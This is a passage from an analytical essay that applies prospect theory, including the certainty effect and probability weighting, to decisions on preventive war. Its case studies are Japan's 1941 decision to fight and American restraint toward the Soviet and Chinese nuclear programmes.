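War is now clearly worse than the decline, at 56.3 against 47.3. The weighting curve still makes a likely defeat seem less likely, but it also makes the small chance of ruin seem larger, and here the second effect is stronger.

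The result depends on the leaders overweighting the 1% chance of ruin, treating it as 4%. If they count it as 1% and otherwise weigh the war as before, the war's weighted loss falls to 45.1 and they fight. If they ignore the chance of ruin and think of the worst case as an ordinary defeat, the weighted loss returns to 41.3 and war looks better still. Prospect theory does not predict whether leaders will overweight such a small chance, count it accurately or ignore it.

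The assumed loss from ruin matters as well. At 1,000, ruin is only 12.5 times as bad as the decline, and many people would put nuclear war much higher. If the loss were more than about 1,600, or twenty times that from the decline, the leaders would keep the peace even if they gave the 1% chance no extra weight. But leaders who neglect the chance will fight however terrible ruin would be, because they multiply the loss by zero.

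With ruin set at 1,000, leaders who weigh its probability accurately would prefer the decline only if the risk of ruin were above about 1.6%. Leaders who overweight the risk would be deterred by a chance of about 0.25%, if the formula held for such small probabilities.

### Decline that is only likely

Now leave out the nuclear risk, so that war again costs 41.3, and suppose that the decline is 90% likely. There is a 10% chance that the rival falters and the state loses nothing by waiting. A 90% chance has a weight of 77.5%, so the cost of keeping the peace becomes:

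0.775 × 47.3 = 36.6

The leaders now prefer peace. If they had reduced the loss from decline by a tenth, it would have fallen to 42.6, and war, at 41.3, would still have looked slightly better. The rest of the fall comes from decline no longer being certain. Lowering the probability from 100% to 90% reduces its weight by 0.23, whereas lowering it from 60% to 50% reduces the weight by only 0.06. A slightly more hopeful forecast should therefore have a substantial effect on a government that regards its decline as certain, but little effect on one that already regards it as roughly an even chance.

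*Hawkish Biases* uses Russian roulette to illustrate how such changes differ in value. Most people feel they should pay more to remove the only bullet from a revolver than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three. With six chambers, the formula for losses gives a drop in weight of 23 points for removing the only bullet and 11 points for going from four to three. Removing one bullet from a full cylinder gives a larger drop, 30 points. This is the closest parallel to learning that decline is not certain after all.

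In the example, the leaders prefer war only if they think decline is at least 96% likely. Just over four points of doubt about the decline would make them choose peace, whereas their estimated chance of winning the war would have to fall by about eight points to have the same effect. Few people could honestly forecast a rival's growth over twenty years with 96% certainty. Leaders who choose war for this reason have therefore probably overstated their confidence in the forecast or stopped thinking of it as a forecast.

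Kahneman and Renshon give an example of how people might come to ignore such doubts. Israel held the Sinai Peninsula after the 1967 war, and during the peace negotiations with Egypt in the 1970s, Israeli hawks argued against returning it because it would be invaluable in another war. It would have been if another war came, but returning it might make that less likely. Kahneman and Renshon interpret the argument's appeal as an instance of the pseudocertainty effect. Similarly, a cabinet that discusses what will happen "when" its rival overtakes it is treating decline as certain. This raises the weight of decline from 77.5% back to 100%, which is enough to make war the preferred choice again.

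### Other parameters and stakes

In every version of the choice without the nuclear risk, the leaders fight if the weight of the chance of defeat is smaller than (loss from decline ÷ loss from defeat)^0.88. In the original example, the weight is 0.717, which is smaller than 0.8^0.88, or 0.822, so the leaders fight.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so multiplying both by ten or a thousand would not change the choice. Tversky and Kahneman found that this was roughly true in their experiment, where people's answers grew about in proportion to the sums and their attitude to the risk stayed the same. But the largest loss they asked about was $400, so their results don't show whether the rule would hold for a nation's losses.

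The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Cost of decline | Cost of war | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 47.3 | 41.3 | War |
| Losses felt in proportion (exponent of 1) | 80.0 | 71.7 | War |
| Milder weighting (d = 0.80) | 47.3 | 45.0 | War |
| Almost no weighting (d = 0.95) | 47.3 | 48.2 | Peace |
| Decline costs 60 | 36.7 | 41.3 | Peace |
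| 95% chance of defeat | 47.3 | 48.9 | Peace |
| Even victory costs 20 | 47.3 | 45.2 | War |

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so the last row includes losses from victory. The leaders would still fight if those losses were no more than about 32.

The preference for war comes mostly from the decision weights. Given those weights, the leaders would choose war even if the value function were a straight line, as long as d was below about 0.90. The function's curve could produce the same choice on its own only if its exponent were below about 0.73, which would mean that large losses felt much more alike to the leaders than they did to Tversky and Kahneman's students. The reasons McGranaghan and her colleagues gave for doubting the certainty effect are therefore also reasons to doubt that these leaders would fight.

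Researchers have not settled on a value of d for the formula. In *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) found that published estimates on average follow the pattern Tversky and Kahneman described, but that the variation between studies is vast. Observable differences between the studies explain little of this variation. The best predictors were the design of the experiment and the way the researchers measured people's choices, neither of which should matter if the parameters describe a stable attitude to risk. The gap between 0.69 and 0.90 leaves some room for error about the average person, but there is no way of knowing on which side of 0.90 a particular cabinet would fall.

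### Power without a unit

The calculation assumes that a state can lose 80 units of power the way a person can lose $80. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that this assumption is usually meaningless. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer the expected value of a gamble to the gamble itself, and risk-seeking if they prefer the gamble. Calculating an expected value requires a scale on which equal steps mean the same thing. Money has this property, because the dollar that turns $2 into $3 also turns $5 into $6. Deaths and unemployment rates have it too. But a decision to go to war or sign a treaty usually affects several aims, such as prestige, territory and the loyalty of allies, which have no common measure.

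This criticism applies to much of the writing on prospect theory and war. O'Neill cites a 1992 article in which Levy wrote that leaders who have suffered losses tend to take excessive risks to recover them, meaning excessive compared with expected value. Without a scale, expected value can't be calculated, so risks can't be judged excessive by that standard. Although a sensible gamble can also fail, O'Neill suspects that scholars have used hindsight instead, because most of the decisions they call risk-acceptant turned out badly.

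Sometimes an outcome can be measured on several scales, and the same person can be risk-seeking on one and risk-averse on another. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain interest rate. Suppose, for example, that the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. With the preferences O'Neill assumes, this person would rather take the gamble than a guaranteed 15%, and so is risk-seeking about interest rates. The two rates would produce about $25,900 and $61,900, an average of $43,900. The same person would accept a guaranteed $42,000 instead of the gamble, and so is risk-averse about money.

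The declining state has the same problem. Suppose its leaders put the loss from decline at 80 and the loss from defeat at 100 when they count territory and trade, but at 90 and 100 when they count the years it would take to recover. War has an expected loss of 85 on both scales, so it is the worse bet on the first and the better bet on the second. An observer could therefore call the same decision reckless or prudent, depending on the scale. The figures of 47.3 and 41.3 are no more reliable than the 80 and 100 used to calculate them.

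O'Neill's remedy is mostly to compare decision makers with one another, or with themselves at another time. Britain and France intervened at Suez in 1956 and the United States stayed out, which may show that the British and French were more willing to take risks than the Americans, but does not show that they were risk-seeking in any absolute sense. Historians could likewise ask, without needing a unit of power, whether a government became more willing to gamble after it came to see its decline as certain.

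The certainty effect can also survive the objection more directly, because it concerns the weights people give to probabilities, and probabilities run from zero to one whatever is at stake. O'Neill mentions in a footnote that some writers use "risk aversion" for this kind of weighting, and treats it as a separate meaning. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky tested the effect with holidays, which have no natural unit either. Most people preferred a certain one-week tour of England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances were 10% for the short tour and 5% for the long one, most preferred the long one.

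As with the losses in pounds, no values for the tours can make both answers consistent with proportional weighting. The first answer implies that the short tour is worth more than half as much as the long one, and the second implies that it is worth less than half. Showing this contradiction doesn't require knowing how much better three weeks are than one, or whether to measure the difference in days, countries or pleasure.

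A researcher could put a similar pair of questions to officials. The first would offer a choice between certain decline and a war with an 85% chance of defeat. The second would divide both probabilities by five, giving a 20% chance of decline or a 17% chance of defeat. With the example's numbers, people who chose war in the first question would choose the chance of decline in the second, because it counts as a loss of 12.2, against 13.4 for the chance of defeat. The researcher would have to allow for careless answers, as in any such test, but would not have to measure power. Historians cannot run this test, because a government facing certain decline makes only the first choice, and its records cannot show what it would have done if both dangers had been unlikely.

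## Japan's decision for war in 1941

In July 1941 Japan sent troops into southern French Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which in practice ended its oil sales to Japan. Japan had bought most of its oil from America, and its army had been fighting in China for four years. Its leaders could give up their gains in China in the hope of buying oil again, live on their stocks, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, which would also mean war with the United States and Britain. On 1 December they decided to go to war.

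Japan's leaders did not expect to win a long war. On 29 July Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued for war before Emperor Hirohito, who asked how Japan would manage a drawn-out one. Nagano had promised victory in his papers, but he answered that he saw no prospect of it. *The Conflict between Realism and Liberalism* (Saito, 2014) quotes the exchange from another admiral's notes. According to the notes, the Emperor seemed to doubt the wisdom of starting a war on those terms.

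### The choice after the oil embargo

The leaders argued over the decision at a series of conferences, whose records Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). Ministers and chiefs of staff settled policy among themselves and then presented it to the Emperor at an Imperial Conference. On 6 September they resolved to decide on war if diplomacy showed no sign of success by early October. When it showed none, the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, resigned, and his army minister, Hideki Tojo, replaced him. On 5 November an Imperial Conference set the war for early December unless the Americans came to terms first.

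Oil made the debate urgent. Nagano had told the Emperor in July that stocks would last about two years, or a year and a half in wartime. By late October he was complaining that the navy burned 400 tons an hour, which is about 3.5 million tons a year. Officials put the national stock at about 8.4 million kilolitres and expected a war to use 5.2 million in its first year and 5 million in its second. Even if Japan captured the southern oilfields and shipped the oil home on schedule, they expected to have only about 150,000 kilolitres left above the emergency reserve after two years.

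The naval balance was also moving against Japan. The Japanese navy estimated that its fleet was about 70% as large as the American one in 1941, and that American shipbuilding would reduce this to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. In *An Introductory Political Economy of the Outbreak of the Japanese-American War*, Saito (2015) notes that America's military budget at the start of the war was only 2.1 times Japan's, a much smaller gap than in steel or cars. The United States had barely begun to convert its industry to war production.

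Early in September, Nagano compared Japan to a gravely ill patient who would slowly fade if left alone but might be saved by an extremely dangerous operation. This is very close to the laboratory choice, with decline as the sure loss and war as the gamble. But the comparison assumes that the patient cannot recover unaided and that no milder treatment exists. At the September conference Nagano also recalled the siege of Osaka Castle. He did not want a peace like the one its defenders made in the winter of 1614, because they had to fight again the next summer in a much weaker position.

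Conceding meant withdrawing from China, which the army refused to do. On 5 November Tojo reminded the conference that Japan had sent a million men there and had suffered more than 100,000 deaths and four years of hardship, and said that all this had to produce results. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, quotes this speech to illustrate how the army saw withdrawal. The extent of the withdrawal was also unclear. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, demanded withdrawal from "China", and historians still disagree about whether that included Manchuria, which Japan had held since 1931.

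Japan's leaders were fairly confident about the first two years of a war and vague about what would follow. They hoped Germany would defeat Britain and the Americans would then see little point in fighting on. On 15 November they adopted a plan for ending the war based on these hopes.

### What the army's economists reported

After the Soviet army defeated Japan at Nomonhan in 1939, Colonel Hideo Iwakuro of the army ministry began to consider a war with Britain and America, and ordered Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru to set up a research unit on economic warfare. Akimaru recruited economists from every school of thought. The central figure was Hiromi Arisawa, who was on leave from Tokyo Imperial University after police arrested him in 1938. The economic historian Kuniaki Makino writes in *Conclusions of the Economic Research by the Army's Akimaru Unit* that the unit's task was to find the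 enemy's weakest points and estimate how long Japan could hold out.

Around the end of 1940, the economists told senior officers that Japan could not fight a war twice the size of the one in China. An army office that probably worked with them estimated in March 1941 that Japan's material strength would fall to 75–80% in the first year of a war and 65–70% in the second. According to Makino, such figures restrained the army in the first half of 1941. Officers wanted to expand southward but accepted that they could not do so by force, and they thought that moving into southern Indochina would not provoke war.

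The unit presented its main reports in July. Makino reproduces the principal findings in a later article on them, *The Survey of Combined Anglo-American Economic War Potential*. The unit found that Britain could not sustain a war of the assumed size alone, but that the United States could easily sustain its own. Within 12 to 18 months of entering the war, the United States could also make up Britain's shortages and still spare $8 billion of war material a year for other countries.

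That surplus left Japan little hope in a long war. The economists found only one serious weakness, Britain's dependence on supplies shipped across the Atlantic. If Germany and Italy sank more than 500,000 tons of British shipping a month, American aid would no longer be enough.

A companion report on Germany predicted that German strength would peak in 1941 and then fall, because the country was short of workers and food and was using up its stocks of arms. To survive a long war, it needed to gain Soviet labour and farmland soon. Germany might manage this if the invasion of the Soviet Union ended in about two months, but if the campaign dragged on, it would have no chance against Britain and America. The report nevertheless advised Japan to strike south for resources.

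Makino concludes that readers could draw almost any conclusion they liked from the reports. They clearly warned Japan's leaders that Japan and Germany could not win a long war, but they also left open the possibility that Britain might fall if Germany won quickly in the east. He argues that the economists did not believe in this possibility. Akimaru's superior, Takekatsu Endo, recalled that they had sensed the mood and added a statement that even such a strong economy might be brought down. After the war Arisawa claimed that the army had burned the report because it was unwelcome, but copies have survived, and wartime researchers cited it freely.

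### Makino's explanation

In a 2018 book on the economists and the war, Makino asks why leaders who knew all this still chose to fight. Part of his answer comes from prospect theory. Without war, Japan faced a slow and apparently certain decline. War would very probably end in a defeat worse than that decline, but its small chance of a tolerable peace made it attractive. The rest concerns how groups make decisions.

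If Japan's leaders saw decline as certain, the certainty effect explains the weight they gave it. The overweighting of small chances explains the appeal of a German victory, which few of them could have thought likely.

These two parts of the explanation overlap. If the leaders saw a 94% chance of disastrous defeat and a 6% chance of escaping without loss, the 1992 formula gives the defeat a weight of about 83%, and either effect can account for the 11-point difference. The hope of success is a separate influence only if success would have brought a gain, such as a larger empire with its own oil. In that case, loss aversion would have made the leaders less willing to go to war.

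Makino's account needs a reference point. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of the leaders' discussions and found them consistent with prospect theory. According to Kobayashi, Levi and Whyte took the reference point to be the planned Japanese-led order in Asia, so any compromise with America counted as a loss. Kobayashi objects that they treated the army, navy and civilian ministers as one decision maker, and that because they started in July 1941, they could not distinguish loss aversion from group pressure to agree.

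He studies only the army, over several decades. It had wanted Manchuria for its resources and as a barrier against the Soviet Union. When Manchuria yielded less than expected, the army pushed into northern China, and then into a full war. The army grew from 17 divisions to 49 by the end of 1940, and military spending rose from about 11% of government expenditure in 1936 to nearly 40%. In 1938 the general staff planned to start reducing its forces if the war was not over by 1940, but commanders in China forced it to back down. By 1941, withdrawal would have meant admitting that ten years of effort had been wasted.

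This explains why the army saw withdrawal as a loss, but not why it preferred war. Kobayashi himself points out that a defeated Japan would have to leave China anyway, after suffering the damage of the war. Since both options could end in loss, loss aversion can't explain the choice to fight. Tojo's appeal to the dead concerned losses Japan had already suffered, and a leader can refuse to accept past losses while still weighing future odds accurately.

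### The part played by the group

People sometimes become more extreme after discussing a risky choice together, and Makino suggests that this helped push Japan's leaders towards war. However, *An Examination of Group Polarization Using Risk Aversion as a Quantitative Index* (Aoki, Kitani and colleagues, 2018), which reports a Japanese experiment, found that groups were more cautious than individuals, particularly over losses. Makino could still be right, since a group may exaggerate whatever its members already lean towards, but he cannot assume that discussion made the leaders bolder.

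The structure of the government may have mattered more. The army and navy did not answer to the prime minister on military matters, and no one person could impose a decision. Tsuneki (2019), introducing the symposium *Risk Choice and Democracy*, says that Makino links this lack of leadership to the choice of a high-risk option. Hatashin (2012) argues in *Japanese organisational decision making in 1941* that the leaders did not really want the war but failed, for organisational reasons, to stop the movement towards it. Kingston reports in *A High-Stakes Gamble* that the historian Eri Hotta takes a similar view, holding that the system left nobody feeling responsible for starting the war.

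If Hatashin is right, prospect theory may be explaining a choice that no individual leader made. Each leader could have thought the war a bad bet but accepted it because open opposition would have meant a fight with another ministry or the fall of the cabinet. To show that probability weighting influenced the decision, a historian would have to find evidence of it in what individual leaders believed and wanted, not only in their collective decision.

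### Kaya's questions

On 1 November the leaders considered three courses: avoid war and endure the hardship, go to war at once, or prepare for war while continuing to negotiate. Finance Minister Okinori Kaya asked Nagano whether the navy would win if Japan kept the peace and the American fleet attacked in three years' time. Nagano said he could not tell. Kaya then asked whether the Americans would attack at all. Nagano said that this was unclear too, and that Kaya should take the chances as even. Kaya thought an attack unlikely and saw no reason to start a war now. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo agreed with him.

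Kaya had distinguished two dangers that were both called "decline". The first was that Japan would run out of oil, which was close to certain if the embargo lasted and Japan neither conceded nor fought. Officials had considered synthetic oil and concluded that it could not fill the gap in time. The second was that America would take advantage of Japan's weakness and attack. Nagano himself judged this no more certain than a coin toss, so the certainty effect gives no reason to think that leaders gave it full weight.

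Nagano replied that Japan could not rely on the enemy staying away. He argued that in three years the Americans would have more ships and stronger defences in the south, so if Japan was ever going to fight, it should do so now. This is a good argument about when to fight an inevitable war, but Kaya had asked whether war was coming. Nagano's reply looks like pseudocertainty, because he compared only the ways of meeting an American attack, as if the attack were certain. The example is ambiguous, though, because he may have understood that an attack was uncertain and simply thought it intolerable for Japan to depend on American goodwill.

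Tojo, by contrast, feared a loss of standing. At the Imperial Conference four days later, he said that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it sat still. He saw that decline as a harm in itself, whether or not the Americans attacked, so he did face something close to a sure loss.

Kaya and Togo consented after the meeting, which had lasted into the early hours of 2 November. Nobody had given them a better estimate of Japan's chances. Togo did win agreement to offer the Americans a limited deal, and both men may have thought that resigning would achieve nothing. Their change of position is better evidence for the organisational account than for a change in how they weighed the odds.

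### Mistaken estimates

Simple error may explain much of what looks like a strange attitude to risk. The Akimaru economists thought that America and Britain together could build little more than 6 million tons of shipping a year. Makino traces this figure to the sum of each country's best year after the First World War, about 4.1 million tons for America in 1919 and 2.1 million for Britain in 1920. The economists had not allowed for welding and prefabrication, and in 1943 the United States alone built 12.5 million tons. The small chance of success came mostly from the hope of starving Britain, which rested on this estimate.

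Japanese planners also underestimated how much merchant shipping they would lose. They expected to lose 800,000 to 1.1 million tons in the first year of war and less in each of the next two. Globe at War's *Japan's Puzzling Failure in Anti-Submarine Warfare During World War II* explains that the planners took these figures from the First World War and overlooked how much the Allies' skill at hunting submarines had limited losses.

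Their expectations of Germany were also out of date. In the July report, everything depended on Germany's Soviet campaign lasting about two months. By the November conference it had lasted more than four, and the Soviet Union was still fighting. By the economists' reasoning, the chance of a favourable end to the war had fallen considerably since July. The leaders may not have noticed, in which case they were misjudging a probability. If they did notice and still found the gamble as attractive, that would be better evidence of overweighting, because the weight they gave to a small chance would have stayed high as the chance fell.

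The leaders also needed the United States to give up. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan 1941 by Eri Hotta*, few of them expected to outlast American industry, but they hoped a crushing blow at Pearl Harbor would make the Americans seek peace. The Americans misjudged Japan too. Saito notes that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, did not believe Japan would go so far as to fight the United States.

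Small errors of this kind compound. Suppose a tolerable peace required four things in sequence: a German victory over the Soviet Union, German use of Soviet resources, the collapse of Britain, and American willingness to settle. If each had an even chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. A planner who put each at 70% would estimate 24%. With the losses assumed in the earlier numerical example, leaders who weighted probabilities in exact proportion would fight if they put their chance of escaping loss above about 18%. Moderate optimism at each step could therefore have led to war without any distortion in the weights.

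### War as a reasoned choice

Other scholars doubt that the decision needs a psychological explanation. In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), Scott Sagan argues that Japan's leaders spent months debating two options they hated, and that choosing war was consistent with their aims and beliefs. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a state that expects a rival to cut off its access to essential goods may have good reason to fight before its stocks run out, even if it would much rather have kept trading. *The Pacific War*, a chapter of a Japanese study of power shifts and preventive war, similarly argues that the American naval programme and the embargo convinced Japan's leaders that they faced a decisive decline that only war could stop.

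Kobayashi takes the opposite view, arguing that a rational army would have withdrawn from China because defeat was very likely and would have been far worse. The historian Akira Iriye, interviewed by Laurence Rees, also called it irrational to think that Japan could fight America, Britain, the Dutch and China together. But Kobayashi's argument depends on withdrawal putting an end to American demands. If the leaders expected the Americans to demand more once Japan was dependent on their oil again, conceding would have looked much worse to them. They may have been wrong to expect this, but that would have been a mistake about American intentions rather than a distortion in how they weighted probabilities.

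Knowing what odds the leaders gave themselves could separate the two readings. In the numerical example, the estimated weights lower the chance of winning needed to choose war from about 18% to about 7%. If the leaders privately put their chance at 10%, their choice of war would be hard to explain without some distortion of this kind, unless they thought peace almost as bad as defeat. No distortion would be needed to explain it if they put their chance at 30%. In the surviving records, they are mostly confident about the first two years of war and uncertain about what would follow, which fits either reading.

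Another way is to compare the same people at different times, as O'Neill advises. The army's officers had held back in the spring of 1941 because they thought Japan could not sustain a long war. When Tojo asked for a new estimate in the autumn, the answer, which Makino quotes, was that nobody could be confident about anything beyond two years. The officers' view of a long war had hardly improved, so greater optimism about it probably does not explain why they were now willing to fight. But the alternative to war had changed. Peace now meant going without oil, which was worse than before and also looked like certain decline. Sagan's and Copeland's explanations require only that peace had become worse, while Makino's also requires that decline looked certain.

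Japan's response to a partial American offer would have been better evidence of whether the certainty effect influenced its decision. On 20 November Japan proposed to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, and its leaders had agreed to call off the war if the talks succeeded in time. American officials drafted a temporary arrangement that included a limited supply of oil, but dropped it and sent Hull's much stiffer terms instead. A few months of oil would have left the balance of power almost unchanged but made decline look less certain. Readiness to stop the attack for so little would favour the certainty effect as an explanation, unless the leaders also took the offer as a sign of better terms to come. Any record of how much oil they thought would be enough, and why, would therefore be more useful than further evidence that they knew America was stronger.

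## American restraint towards the Soviet and Chinese bombs, 1946 to 1964

Unlike Japan in 1941, the United States twice let a military advantage go without fighting to keep it. It was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and China tested one in October 1964. American officials expected both countries to build the bomb, and some wanted to attack before they did.

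These decisions test the argument from the certainty effect. If leaders expected a large and certain loss and still kept the peace, then the effect is weaker than Japan's decision suggests, or something else outweighed it. If they thought the loss was avoidable or small, the argument gives no reason to expect war. Their view of how likely a war was to fail or spread also matters, because the prospect of a bad enough war would deter them however much weight they gave to the decline.

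### The end of the American monopoly

In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, argued that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) quotes this and several similar proposals. Within months of the end of the Second World War, an intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a nuclear strike if Soviet industry and science came close to making an attack on the United States possible. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured preventive action because he thought a great-power war inevitable and expected it to be far worse once both sides had the bomb.

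The United States could not have carried out such a strike at the time. In April 1947 it had no atomic bombs ready for immediate use, and in July it had 13. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the defence secretary and the air force chief of staff recommended that President Truman consider a plan that called for about 100 bombs, but the country had only 50, and 32 bombers to carry them. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs that even atomic attacks on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

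Silverstone concludes that these shortages left America's moral limits untested. But the shortages were partly Truman's choice. He believed the United States could stay well ahead for years and never ordered a crash programme to build the force a preventive war would have needed. A president who saw a large and certain loss coming would have had reason to order one.

### What NSC 68 said about war

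After the Soviet test, American officials reviewed the country's whole strategy in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council paper completed in April 1950. *NSC 68* estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 bombs and expected it to have 200 by mid-1954, when it could deliver about half of them on American targets. The paper described American military strength as improving but "declining relative to the USSR", the situation in which Levy says the preventive motive arises.

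The drafters compared four courses of action: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up American and allied strength. They doubted that war would work. The United States could deliver "a powerful blow" with atomic weapons, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, and the long struggle that followed would cripple Western Europe.

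They also objected on moral and political grounds. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people abroad would doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a stable order after a victory. The drafters therefore rejected preventive war and accepted only pre-emption, an attack made when a Soviet blow was already on its way or about to come.

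The drafters did not regard the decline as certain. They feared that a "disastrous situation" might arise in 1954, but only "on a continuation of our present programs", which they wanted to change. The United States devoted about 22% of its $255 billion national product to its armed forces, foreign aid and investment, and could raise this to more than half in an emergency, as it had in the Second World War. The Soviet Union already devoted about 40% of a $65 billion product to its forces and investment, and the drafters thought it could reach only about 50%. Japan's planners in 1941 had no comparable way to reverse the trend, because their rival had the spare industrial capacity.

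NSC 68 even called the build-up the way to "the only sure victory", although it admitted that the build-up would be dangerous. A reader who accepted this phrase would have seen peace as the certain option, and the certainty effect would then have discouraged war. But the drafters were arguing for an expensive programme, so they had an incentive to make the alternatives look bad. The paper is good evidence of which arguments they expected to persuade a president, and weaker evidence of what had persuaded them.

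The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 revived proposals for preventive war. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war of aggression in the cause of peace. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's five atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to, and he lost his post. Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", and VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006) quotes him as saying of starting a war, "You don't prevent anything but peace".

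### Eisenhower's deliberations

Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in 1953, was more willing to consider preventive war. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb that year, and Eisenhower worried about what an endless arms race would do to the United States. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost "would either drive us to war – or into some form of dictatorial government". In those circumstances, he added, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment.

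Eisenhower came closer here than any other American president to describing a sure loss. He expected a continuing arms race to end in one of two terrible outcomes, and so he raised the possibility of war. When Winston Churchill suggested that the West might act before the Soviet Union had as many bombs as America, Eisenhower replied that "it ought to be considered". In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the country should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union, adding that he had asked this before and had never been facetious. Silverstone takes both remarks from *A Wasting Asset*, an article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg on how American strategists reacted to the shrinking nuclear lead.

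Dulles shared the fear but proposed a "spectacular effort" to relax tensions with the Soviet Union. He thought the United States could not match a dictatorship's ability to squeeze resources out of its people, and that trying would "bust us". The two men started from nearly the same premises and differed mainly over whether a settlement was possible. Eisenhower neither accepted Dulles's proposal nor chose war.

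In August 1954 Eisenhower told a press conference that preventive war was "an impossibility today" and that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed it. By the end of the year he had signed NSC 5440, which committed the United States and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war".

Silverstone finds three reasons for the decision. By 1954 the United States could not prevent Soviet retaliation, which officials expected to kill millions of Americans. Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having, and asked what anyone would do with the world after winning "such a catastrophic nuclear war". Finally, he could not assemble Congress in secret to debate and declare a surprise war.

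The second reason would also rule out war in the earlier numerical example, where the leaders would fight only if victory was much less bad for them than decline. Eisenhower seems to have thought that winning a nuclear war might be nearly as bad as losing one. If so, the gamble would be unattractive however much leaders underweighted the chance of defeat.

Silverstone treats Eisenhower's objections as practical, though a question about what the world would be like after a nuclear war may be partly moral. Others raised explicitly moral objections. Vermont Public's *Preempt or Prevent* recounts that General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, told Eisenhower that a proposal to attack was "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation had been founded". Dulles wrote that nobody should claim the power to decide that killing tens of millions of people would benefit mankind.

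The public also opposed preventive war. In a Gallup poll in August 1954, 76% of respondents disagreed with going to war while America still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 13% agreed. Yet in October, 64% thought a major war with the Soviet Union was bound to come sooner or later. If opinion did not move much between the two polls, at least 40% of Americans expected a major war but opposed starting it while America had the advantage, though Gallup did not ask them why.

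### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

China was a much weaker opponent. It had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, and the United States had far more of them than in 1950. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace how his administration responded. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy believed a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be ready to act.

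In April the Joint Chiefs listed options that included sabotage or invasion by the Nationalist Chinese on Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on the nuclear sites, and a single tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, advised that it was "unrealistic to use overt military force". He warned that China might retaliate, the war might escalate, and China might not keep any promise it made under pressure. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence".

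In July 1963 Kennedy therefore instructed his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would "take Soviet action" or "accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev was not interested in any case, and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained".

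American officials kept looking for ways to act alone or with Taiwan. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack on China's nuclear sites. They had a plan by December, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another operation like the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which had depended more on hope than on realistic planning.

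### The State Department's second opinion

Kennedy had called the Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone had thoroughly studied what it would change. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, completed such a study in October 1963. He concluded that the bomb would not alter "the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia for the indefinite future. American forces could strike China without China being able to strike back at the United States. Johnson thought the Chinese wanted the weapon to deter attacks on their own territory, and that it was "exceedingly unlikely" they would use it first unless the mainland came under serious attack. He advised that "present policies require no change", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

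Johnson expected a Chinese bomb to do political harm, because China's neighbours might become more deferential to Beijing and India or Japan might want bombs of their own. But he thought the United States could offset much of this by reassuring its allies and keeping strong conventional forces nearby.

In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on whether to attack China's nuclear sites. American intelligence might not have found them all. Destroying the known ones would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. A covert raid by commandos from Taiwan was the most politically feasible option, but the raiders might have had to hit several sites at almost the same time. Johnson judged the threat not serious enough to justify "great political costs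 or high military risks".

His doubts about intelligence were justified. American analysts believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Johnson himself had said might be impossible to complete. The plant had produced its first usable material in January 1964, and a successful raid on Baotou alone would have left it running.

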